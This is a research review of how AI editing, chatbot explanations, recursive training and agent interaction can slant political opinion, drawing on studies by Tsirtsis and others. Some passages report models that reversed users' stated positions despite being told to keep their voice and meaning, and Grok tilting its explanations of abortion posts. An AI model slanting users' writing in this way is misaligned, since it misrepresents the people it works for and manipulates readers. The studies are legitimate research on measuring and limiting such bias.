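The researchers collected human-written tweets and single-sentence arguments on 13 contested topics: abortion, atheism, climate change, cloning, the death penalty, feminism, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy, school uniforms, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They asked nine models from Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba to improve the tweets and turn the arguments into posts. In the system prompt, they told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

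The researchers used five programs that convert a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against the topic) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its numbers with the averages for texts that people had labelled as for or against. This method agreed with the human labels for about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments. An edit's slant is the text's score after the edit minus its score before. For example, in one tweet tagged #feminist, a user joked that wanting a better world must make them ugly. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud statement about being "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

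Most models shifted the tweets in similar directions. Google's Gemma 3 12B made them more favourable on every topic except atheism, and models from Meta and Mistral did much the same. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B added little slant except on feminism. Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump, so part of the slant may come from a tendency toward upbeat wording rather than a political leaning. That can't be the whole explanation, since upbeat wording wouldn't turn posts against atheism.

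The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's position, because few people would publish an edit that contradicts their own view. But such reversals were common and mostly in one direction. The next table shows them for Gemma and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Topic | Gemma: against became for | Gemma: for became against | Luna: against became for | Luna: for became against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
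| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (tweets) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Some of these reversals are probably scoring errors. The researchers used only posts that the method had placed on the correct side before editing, so any mistake it made on the edited versions would count as a reversal. The method is right only about 82% of the time on feminism. Human readers would need to check the less clear cases, but some reversals are obvious. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a tweet containing #AbortionIsMurder as one containing #ProChoice, and a Mistral model turned a sarcastic tweet about melting ice, tagged #climatechangehoax, into a sincere one tagged #ClimateAction.

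As another check, the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views while editing. Its slant moved as expected, and on abortion a sufficiently conservative instruction reversed it. The scores therefore respond to political views, although this doesn't prove that a score showing no slant is exactly neutral.

A model's stated opinions are an imperfect guide to how it edits. The researchers asked each model to write a statement about each topic and compared the statement's position with the slant of the model's edits. Models that wrote favourably about a topic tended to edit posts in its favour, but the correlation was moderate. The models wrote favourably about atheism but edited posts to be less favourable to it. Most of the audits of political bias described so far measured models' stated opinions about politics, so they might have missed this.

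### How the slant could grow

To work out what happens when many people use the same editor, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how people influence one another's opinions. Each person has an original view between 0 and 1. In every round, their new opinion is a weighted average of that original view, with weight L, and the posts of people they follow, with weight 1 − L. A high L means a stubborn person. The AI changes each post before others read it:

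f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here x is the writer's opinion, m is the share of it that survives the edit, and v is the position the AI treats as neutral and leaves alone. If m = 0.9 and v = 0.8, a post at 0.5 moves to 0.53, a post at 0.8 stays there, and a post at 0.9 falls to 0.89.

Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5, that L = 0.2, and that the AI edits every post. After each round, everyone's opinion is

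0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08) = 0.164 + 0.72x

where x is their opinion in the previous round. Opinions go from 0.5 to 0.524, 0.541 and 0.554, and stop changing when x = 0.164 + 0.72x. This means that 0.28x = 0.164, so x is about 0.586. One edit moves a post by 0.03, but the whole network ends up 0.086 from where it started, nearly three times as far.

The shift grows because the AI keeps editing posts that already reflect its earlier edits. Each round adds 72% as much movement as the round before, as in the toy feedback loop with g = 0.72. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes position.

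In general, the final shift is the shift from one edit multiplied by

(1 − L) / (1 − m(1 − L))

This holds for any network in which everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence. With m = 0.9, the multiplier is above 1 only if L, the weight people give their original views, is below about 0.47. If L is higher, the final shift is smaller than the shift from a single edit.

The effect also shrinks when only some posts are edited, because the unedited posts dilute the edited ones. The next table extends the example, assuming the edited posts are spread evenly through the network. Shifts are in points on a 100-point scale, and a single edit moves a post by 3 points.

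| Weight on original view (L) | AI edits every post | AI edits 60% | AI edits 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The answer therefore depends heavily on L, which nobody has measured for these topics. At an L of 0.2, other people's posts count four times as much as a person's own original view. That value seems far too low for the many people who have held their opinions on abortion for decades. It may be more realistic for a new subject on which few people have made up their minds.

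### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on real networks of Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus users. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. The researchers replaced the straight-line formula with Gemma's measured edits and divided the users into two camps, one with original views around 0.25 and the other around 0.75. Some users passed all their posts through Gemma, and the rest never used it.

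In one set of runs, 40% of users originally leaned in favour of abortion. Without AI, the average opinion stayed opposed, but it moved towards support as more people used Gemma. The researchers then varied stubbornness and the sizes of the camps while 60% of users had AI edit their posts. The final shift was at most about nine times the average shift from a single edit, and it was largest when the camps were almost equal and the AI favoured the slightly smaller one.

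A ninefold increase is hard to get from the simple formula. Its multiplier is always less than (1 − L)/L, where L is the weight people give their original views, so L would have to be below a tenth. Gemma's measured edits don't follow a straight line, which can make the multiplier larger. But nine times a very small slant may still be small, and the result doesn't show how stubborn real users are. The follower links were real, but the opinions and people's influence on one another were invented.

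In another version, people became less stubborn when those around them disagreed, and used AI less when they held strong opinions. The average still moved towards the AI's side. It moved further when people with strong opinions were more reluctant to use AI, and less when disagreement reduced people's stubbornness more easily. Both results are the opposite of what the simple formula would suggest, and the researchers don't explain why. The numbers in the table above are therefore only a rough guide.

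### A pull towards one position

In the formula, the AI pulls everyone towards v, so it can slant opinion without polarising it. Suppose two communities never read each other's posts, and one starts at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, with L, m and v as before. The first settles at 0.44 and the second at 0.73. Both have moved towards the AI's position of 0.8, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.29.

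An AI with a fixed position also dampens shifts in public opinion, even those towards its own side. If everyone's original view moved from 0.5 to 0.6, the settled opinion would move from 0.586 to 0.657, so a shift of 10 points would become one of 7. The AI would echo the shift if its position, v, also moved by 10 points, and amplify it if v moved further.

A fixed v is a fair assumption only over the life of one model, because companies replace their models and some models learn from their users. The calculation shows that an editor with a consistent slant can hold back a change in norms instead of amplifying it.

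Polarisation is possible under other conditions. An editor could strengthen posts on both sides, which the formula cannot represent, and Röttger and colleagues found that AI writing assistance made people seem more extreme. People who started out in agreement could also diverge if they used rival assistants. If two separate communities began at 0.5, one using an editor with v = 0.8 and the other an editor with v = 0.2, they would settle at 0.586 and 0.414.

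If people in one community used those two editors equally, the opposing slants would cancel out on average. But competition between companies may not have this effect, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that different companies' models tend to lean the same way. An editor that adds almost no slant would help more, and Qwen3 8B came fairly close on most topics.

### Why the make-up of a group matters

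The formula also implies that the same AI can affect two communities differently, because the pull depends on how far their views are from v. If the other numbers stay the same, a neutral assistant with v = 0.5 would have no effect on a community that agreed on 0.5, but would move one that agreed on 0.9 down to 0.79.

A simulation published in October 2026 found a similar pattern without using the formula. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) had language models play people discussing 50 controversial statements on questions such as whether parents should be able to genetically modify their unborn children. In each of 50,000 group discussions, the simulated people rated a statement on a five-point scale, exchanged views over several rounds and remembered their last four exchanges. In most conditions they also consulted an AI assistant. Some groups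 had four very similar people, and others had seven people with more varied backgrounds.

The researchers measured how far the average final rating was from the average in discussions without an assistant. An assistant told to be neutral, with no information about the user, made a difference of 0.069 points in mixed groups and 0.123 points in similar ones. An assistant told to disagree made a difference of 0.123 points in mixed groups and 0.128 points in similar ones. In mixed groups, the difference rose to 0.211 points when the disagreeing assistant also had a profile of the user, with details such as religion. Knowing only the user's previous answer did not have this effect.

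Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded people push one another towards extreme views, and that a neutral assistant interrupts this. So in their simulation, a harmless-sounding AI instruction has its largest effect where people hear few other opinions. They propose that regulators could require companies to tell chatbots to be neutral, but acknowledge that this might also reduce the diversity of views.

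The study's measure captures the size of a difference but not its direction, so it cannot establish that groups became more moderate. The measure is also never negative, so random variation between two sets of discussions would look like influence even if the assistant had none. Comparing two sets without an assistant would show how large this effect is. Most importantly, the participants were all language models, which tend to give more uniform answers than people do, so the study is better as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about real groups.

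### What the opinion model leaves out

People have to choose to use an AI editor, and may not want to. LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, told Bloomberg that the site's tool for polishing posts before publication was "not as popular as I thought it would be", according to Entrepreneur. He thought members feared a backlash if their posts seemed AI-written. In July 2026 LinkedIn replaced the tool with a proofreader meant to leave the user's voice unchanged, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*.

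However, Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites a study by Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors, which flagged 40% of long posts on LinkedIn and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. Many members apparently use other companies' chatbots instead. The slant would then depend on which chatbots they use and how they word their requests, and LinkedIn could not remove it by changing its own tool.

In the opinion model, readers also accept each post's apparent position. Real readers may distrust a post that sounds like AI, ignore it or argue with it. On X they can also ask Grok to check it, a use that Bobek and colleagues describe. But the model also leaves out any effect of the edit on the writer. In the co-writing experiments, a slanted assistant changed the writer's own opinion, which would add to the shift.

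Finally, nobody in the model follows or unfollows anyone. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) points out that most earlier research studied how AI changes conversations between people researchers had brought together, not how it changes whom people talk to afterwards. If AI made opponents' posts easier to read, people might keep following more of their opponents. Under the simple formula, this would not change the average shift as long as everyone kept the same total influence, but it would bring separate communities closer together.

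### Grok's explanations of posts about abortion

A platform can also influence how readers understand a post without editing it. X has an "Explain this post" button that gets background from Grok. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested it on 78 tweets about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They sent each tweet to Grok 4.1 Fast five times, using the instructions xAI publishes for the feature and letting the model search the web and X. Each reply contained three short claims, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

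When the tweet was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its position and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half supporting and 4% opposing when the tweet was pro-life. After accounting for repeated measurements of the same tweets, the researchers estimate that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life tweet than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points. It was also 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice tweet.

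To find the cause, the researchers removed the feature's four guidelines for a good answer one at a time. The cause was the guideline to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. "Based" is online slang for saying what one thinks even if others disapprove. This guideline added about 20 points to the difference in support, and without it neither difference was statistically significant. A guideline to use scientific evidence made Grok take sides more often but did not produce the same tilt.

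This comparison is stronger evidence than the original 24-point difference. That difference might have arisen because the pro-life tweets contained more claims that Grok could support with facts, or because GPT-5.4 judged the two sides differently. Neither would easily explain why the difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed one sentence. xAI had not told Grok to oppose abortion, so a general instruction to challenge the mainstream can give a chatbot a slant on a subject it never mentions. As with Grok's extremist posts in July 2025, the company could change the result by editing the system's instructions, without retraining the model.

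The audit covered only abortion, and the tweets were about ten years old. It didn't test whether the claims were false, and even an accurate fact can support one side. The study measured Grok's output but not its effect on readers, so it is unknown how much these explanations change people's views of abortion or their estimates of how many people oppose it.

### Does European law cover this kind of slant?

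Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act probably doesn't cover slant in AI-edited posts. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the researchers doubt that such a slant would qualify. The act's stricter rules on influencing elections apply only to systems intended to do so. Its rules on labelling AI text would probably not require LinkedIn or X to tell readers that AI had edited someone's post.

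Other readings of the act are broader. In March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated it wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible vice-president of the European Commission, that the most important developers must assess risks to democracy as systemic risks (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). As an example of what could go wrong, they cited a company adopting "more extreme political positions". According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance lists harmful manipulation among the risks needing particular attention and also mentions harm to democratic processes. Neither document settles whether an unintended slant in edited text counts as such a risk.

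Tsirtsis and colleagues also describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but Verdict reports that its rules for general-purpose models, the ones relevant here, took effect on 2 August 2025. It says enforcement starts a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, seems more relevant. It requires the largest services to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think that slanted edits could have such effects, but they doubt that a court would agree without evidence that the edits cause harm.

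It is becoming clearer that the Digital Services Act can apply to chatbots. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Grok's functions on X include providing context for users' posts (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026). In August the Commission also brought ChatGPT under the act by classifying it as a very large search engine, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

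Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that X should already have assessed Grok, but finds that none of the company's three annual risk reports did. She focuses on the sexualised images of children that Grok generated, which are plainly illegal, and asks how regulators would handle more contested harms if they cannot enforce the law in that case. A slant in explanations of abortion posts would be much harder to prosecute. The Commission would first have to show that the slant affects public debate, which would require data on real readers that X holds and outside researchers mostly lack.

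## What happens when models learn from other models' text or talk to each other?

An AI-edited post can influence later models as well as readers, because developers train models on public posts. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) lists three ways AI-written text gets into training data. People publish it on the web, where it makes up a growing share of the text. Software requests it from a model, and the replies end up in later training collections. Developers also have models write training examples, called synthetic data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that synthetic data over-represents majority views, so a "student" model trained on it can learn an exaggerated version of its "teacher" model's biases.

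When models learn from other models' text or talk to each other, rare political views could disappear, an existing slant could grow, or the mix of views could stay about the same.

### How rare views disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output first lose rare content. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original human text and often has much less variety.

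Chance alone can remove a rare view from training data. If one post in 1,000 expresses an unusual view, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 posts picked at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them expresses it. In that case, a model trained only on those posts would have no examples of the view, and neither would a later model trained only on the first model's output.

Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write continuations of passages from those articles, trained the next version on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later versions were worse at predicting real articles and sometimes wrote text that the first version would never have produced. When each round of training also included a random tenth of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

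In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that people have exaggerated the danger of model collapse. They found eight definitions of the term in the research, and point out that many alarming results assume developers throw away all earlier data after each round. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more pessimistic proof, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model can stop improving without becoming useless. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that the loss of rare content is a real threat.

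Losing rare content would probably make models slow to reflect changes in political norms, because a view that is gaining acceptance usually starts out rare. This would apply equally to a new slur and to a minority's new name for itself.

### GPT-2 and the news

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a political slant grows when a model learns from its own writing. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They cut the articles into short blocks, had the model continue each one, and used the continuations as training text for the next round. They did this for ten rounds.

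To measure slant, they trained another model to sort articles into left, centre and right. On real articles, it scored 0.92 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. An unslanted GPT-2 should have produced about a third of each kind, but before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right and only about 5% leaned left. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 54.5%, and they report that the slant grew significantly after the second round of training on the model's own output.

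Feedback cannot have caused the rise to 54.5%, because the model had not yet trained on its own text. Wang and colleagues explain that training can strengthen a slant even on balanced data, if the parts of the model that carry the slant also help it predict the new text.

One example began with an NBC News article about Trump's difficulty softening his position on immigration. The first fine-tuned version replaced "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal immigrants" and left out the article's criticism. By the fourth round, the text praised Trump as "a man of action".

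### Is a growing slant different from collapse?

GPT-2's writing also deteriorated and was largely incoherent by the tenth round. The classifier had learned from real articles, so its labels for near-nonsense mean little, and the growth in the early rounds is better evidence.

Wang and colleagues argue that the growing slant and the deterioration had different causes. In a simulation, they drew 10,000 numbers from a balanced distribution with an average of 0.5. They then estimated the distribution, giving more weight to numbers that were likely under an earlier, slanted estimate. As they repeated this with new numbers drawn from each result, the average drifted towards 0.6, the average of the slanted estimate. Without the weights it did not drift, so chance losses from sampling were not the cause.

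However, the weights build in the assumption that a model learns more from text it already rates as likely. The simulated distribution also narrowed each round, which counts as collapse under one of Schaeffer and colleagues' eight definitions.

The other evidence comes from the neurons (small computing units) in 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Changes in 553 of the 9,216 neurons were significantly correlated with changes in slant, while changes in only one were correlated with text quality. This is suggestive, but the researchers did not alter the neurons to see the effect, and quality might depend on many small changes that their strict test missed.

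They also tried three countermeasures. Training for five times as long, which brought the model closer to memorising its data, slowed the slant's growth only in early rounds and made the writing worse. Keeping a random 10% of the human articles in each round worked much better, as did keeping all the data from earlier rounds. In the 2024 version of the study, both methods prevented the collapse and even reduced the slant. In the published version, however, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that the slant continued to grow even when collapse was under control.

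### Do newer models behave the same way?

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and had no post-training, and in the main experiment it learned only from its own output after the first round. Companies mix and filter their training data and test their chatbots for political slant. Most current chatbots also lean left, not right. The experiment is good evidence that a slant can grow without anyone intending it, but it can't be used to predict the direction or speed of that growth in a commercial model.

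The closest later test, *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), had a different result. Kovač, Perez and colleagues used four newer models, each with one to two billion parameters, and tweets by US senators. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh model on a pool of tweets, then added its output and some new human tweets to the pool. They did this with five mixes of left-wing and right-wing tweets.

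| Human tweets at the start | Slant of the output after 20 generations |
|---|---|
| Strongly left or strongly right | Weaker |
| Moderately left | Stronger |
| Moderately right | Reversed |

The text generally became more neutral. Tweets from both extremes grew rarer, while the share of moderately partisan ones hardly changed. This is closer to homogenisation than to polarisation, although results from the moderate mixes suggest that the models also shifted the text to the left.

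Using a general collection of tweets, Kovač and colleagues also varied the share of new text written by AI. When AI wrote one in sixteen of the new tweets, quality and variety hardly changed. Both fell further at one in eight and one in four, then levelled off once AI wrote about half. In another test, the properties of text from one platform seldom affected what models wrote in the style of another. If the same is true of politics, which they did not test, a political shift on Reddit might mainly change how models write Reddit posts.

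In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender stereotypes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on biographies and then repeatedly on its own versions of them. They measured how much the model's ability to identify someone's occupation differed between men and women. When the model continued the openings of real biographies, this gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round and reached 19.4 by the fifth. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed in the first round (from 42.1% to 42.0%), so a company that checked only general performance could miss the gap's early growth.

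When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap score rose to 18.8 by the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then its knowledge score was 24.6%, about what guessing would score on a four-option test. The bias may have shrunk only because the model had become bad at the task for everyone.

### When does a slant stop growing?

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) derives a condition under which training data stays stable as model outputs are added to it. A model causes little drift if its outputs match the frequencies in its training data, and more if it favours the most likely answer.

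Suppose 60% of human-written posts support a policy and 40% oppose it. If a model matches these frequencies, adding its posts to the training data doesn't change the split. If it instead over-produces the more common view, it might write 70/30. A second model trained only on those posts, and exaggerating by another 10 points, would write 80/20, and two more rounds would eliminate the minority view.

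Fresh human text limits this. If half of each round's new posts come from people who are still split 60/40, the second model learns from a 65/35 mix and writes 75/25. The third writes 77.5/22.5, and the majority share approaches a limit of 80%. This is the same toy feedback loop, with g equal to AI's share of the new text.

In general, if each model exceeds the slant of its training data by at most δ, the total excess over human text can never be more than

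δ × (m + k)/m

where m is the number of human-written texts added each round and k is the number of AI-written ones. With δ at 10 points, the limits are:

| AI's share of new text | Largest possible excess | Largest share for the 60% view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 points | 71% |
| 25% | 13 points | 73% |
| 50% | 20 points | 80% |
| 80% | 50 points | no useful limit |

If the models' exaggeration stays constant at 10 points, their output is slanted but still echoes changes in public opinion. If people moved from 60/40 to 65/35 in the 50% case, the models would eventually move from 80/20 to 85/15. If a model always gave the most common answer, its output would stay the same when support for an answer rose from 60% to 65%, but would reverse when support rose from 49% to 51%.

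The formula assumes that people keep writing as they did before. If reading AI text shifted people's own writing a tenth as far as the models' output moved, human text would do less to limit the models' drift, and the limit in the 50% case would rise from 20 points to about 22.

### What the stability experiments found

Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea on an image-labelling model that exaggerated gender stereotypes. In activities whose original labels were 70% female, the first model labelled 90% of people as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled four-fifths of the new images and 95% when it labelled half. In activities where most of the people were men, the labels became more male. The gap between the two groups of activities widened because the model favoured the likelier answer in each. The same might happen to two political communities if a model exaggerated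 the majority view in each.

They also had GPT-2 complete sentences from web pages, some of them toxic. In each round, the model wrote four-fifths of the new text. The human text was toxic 23% of the time, and the first model's output 14.5%. With a method that chose words partly at random, toxicity was still 14.5% after 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it fell to 11.5%. The loop made norm-breaking speech rarer here because the model produced less of it than the human text contained from the start.

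Wang and colleagues also found a growing slant when the model chose words at random, so random selection isn't a complete solution. The slant could grow this way if the model's probabilities were already slanted. Post-training can skew a chatbot's probabilities, which may be why Gemini's answers clustered around the most popular one when it imitated survey respondents.

Many models learn from one another's text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that a model can learn entirely from another model's text without collapsing, provided the other model learns only from stable sources. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that variety among models also helps limit collapse. But variety may help less with politics, because models from different companies often lean the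 same way.

### Can AI agents form their own norms?

Models can also influence each other through conversation, without retraining. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of AI agents, usually 24 copies of the same model. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see only its own last few turns, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

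For all four models tested, groups of agents settled on a single letter, most within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents did too.

Agents settled on some letters far more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In one test with the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, indistinguishable from an even split. By the third turn they chose it 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on which letter was involved. Agents then encountered M more often and copied it. Most audits of political bias test one chatbot at a time, so they could miss a slant that arises this way.

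The researchers next added agents that always chose the losing letter, to see how many it took to convert everyone else. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker convention without any such agents. With Llama 3, a single agent in a group of 48 (2%) could overturn the weaker convention. One convention among Llama 2 agents held until 67% of the group opposed it. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

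Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have encountered this well-known game in their training data and be repeating its usual result. The 2025 reply argues that researchers can still study genuine group behaviour in these systems. Prior knowledge could explain why the agents reached agreement, but it explains less convincingly why they favoured M, since the standard theory of the game predicts no favourite.

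The more important limitation for politics is that the agents had no opinions to give up when they chose a letter, and earned points only for matching. Political norms involve convictions, disapproval and sometimes law, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how many bots it would take to change what people accept.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, offered a less controlled test. It opened in January 2026 and reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026).

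*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month. It reports that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. This looks like human conformity, but shared instructions or similar underlying models could also make agents write alike. Randomly assigning agents to communities would help separate these explanations.

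*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, describes much weaker social interaction. Conversations were shallow, agents seldom replied to those who had replied to them, and many posts followed templates. The two studies cover different periods and measure different things, so both may be accurate. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, so a small share of posts could have had most of the influence on what agents copied.

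It is also unclear how much of this behaviour came from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop, but the study of its first days could not rule out that people or simple bots wrote some of the posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz whose title describes Moltbook as a network "any human can control". If people were controlling popular accounts, some of the norms that seemed to come from agents may have come from those people.

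## Can feedback from users lock in opinions or drive models apart?

When users rate a chatbot's answers, its developer may use the ratings to train the next version. This completes the feedback loop even if nobody posts AI text online.

Researchers disagree about the effects of user feedback. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts that users will converge on the same beliefs, some of them false, and that new evidence will then have little effect on those beliefs. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how models could instead grow apart, as people with different politics choose different models and each model learns from its own audience.

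### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that crime is rising. The company trains the next version on his conversation and many others, and that version tells him that crime is rising. If he takes this as independent confirmation, he counts his own opinion twice. He then repeats the claim more confidently, and the following version is trained on those conversations too. The company makes a similar mistake if it treats users' ratings as independent of what its model has already told them.

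Qiu and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model with one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every person makes an imperfect measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then combines everyone's estimates. The people never talk to one another. Let a be the AI's trust in each person and b each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means treating the other's evidence as equal to one's own, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth of its stated strength. The outcome changes at the point where

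(N − 1) × a × b = 1

Suppose N = 101 and a and b are both 0.1. If each of the 100 people has one unit of evidence, the AI gives each unit a tenth of its full weight and ends up with ten units. Each person then gives those ten units a tenth of their weight and gains one unit, as much as they contributed. In the first round, most of that gain comes from other people's measurements, which are new to the person, but the gain in the next round includes the same measurements again.

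When trust is exactly 0.1, the group still finds the right answer but becomes overconfident. Above 0.1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while real measurements arrive at a steady rate, so new measurements soon have almost no effect and the estimate stays where it is. The product (N − 1)ab therefore plays the same role as g in the toy feedback loop. If a and b were both 0.2, each trip around the loop would quadruple the evidence that went in.

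This seems to make lock-in very easy, since with a million users, a and b would each need to be only about 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. If a company's training gave all its users together the weight of one person, (N − 1)a would be 1, and lock-in would require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves. A chatbot that learned from a single user would also be hard to lock in, because the condition would be ab > 1. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation only shrinks the echo chamber to one person, but by their formula, lock-in would then require much more trust.

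In the proof, a belief is "false" if it isn't exactly right, so an estimate that settles early, after 100 people have made independent measurements, may be only slightly wrong. Lock-in would do more harm if people shared an error from the start or if the facts changed later. Many political questions have no correct value to measure, but a public that had stopped responding to new information would also be slow to change its norms. Lock-in would then dampen later shifts instead of amplifying them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and anything models learn from sources other than their users, would counteract lock-in.

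### A simulation with 100 agents

To see how this might happen in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulate 100 people and the expert they consulted. The people's opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. In each round, the expert read everyone's opinion and announced its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs.

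On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the 0-to-1 scale. In the Ginsburg run, they began in two camps with an average close to 0.5 and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They told the expert to pick one of the group's existing opinions, which discards all the others. They told the agents that the expert was knowledgeable. They also required the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not answer "it's a complex issue", whereas people who consult a chatbot can stay undecided.

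Qiu and colleagues also report no run without the shared expert, so their simulation does not show how much of the convergence the expert caused. Another simulation suggests that this missing comparison matters. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), variation in opinion fell by 44% over ten rounds when AI agents had no contact with others, with almost all of the fall occurring by the second round. It fell by 86% when every agent in a group was connected to every other. The fall was larger with contact, but about half of it happened without any.

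Double counting may not be the cause either. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found that groups of AI agents settle on shared errors because they follow the majority. Hiding the agents' confidence from one another made no difference, and groups of 24 were no more prone to this than groups of six. But both confidence and group size are essential in Qiu and colleagues' formula.

### Do WildChat users narrow their concerns?

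Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in among real users. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, whose users got free access through a website in exchange for letting researchers record their chats. The researchers used 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year, and removed 97,809 that looked like automated requests.

They used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", and sorted these into a tree of ever larger clusters. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster containing both. The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest cluster containing each pair always had 1,000 concepts. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely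 related to morality, politics or religion.

| Test | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over the year | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 conversations over the year | Rose |
| Trend after the switch to GPT-3.5's June 2023 version | Turned downwards |
| Trend after the switch to GPT-3.5's January 2024 version | Turned downwards |
| Trend after the switch to GPT-4's January 2024 version | Turned downwards |
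| The same heavy users, after more version switches | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

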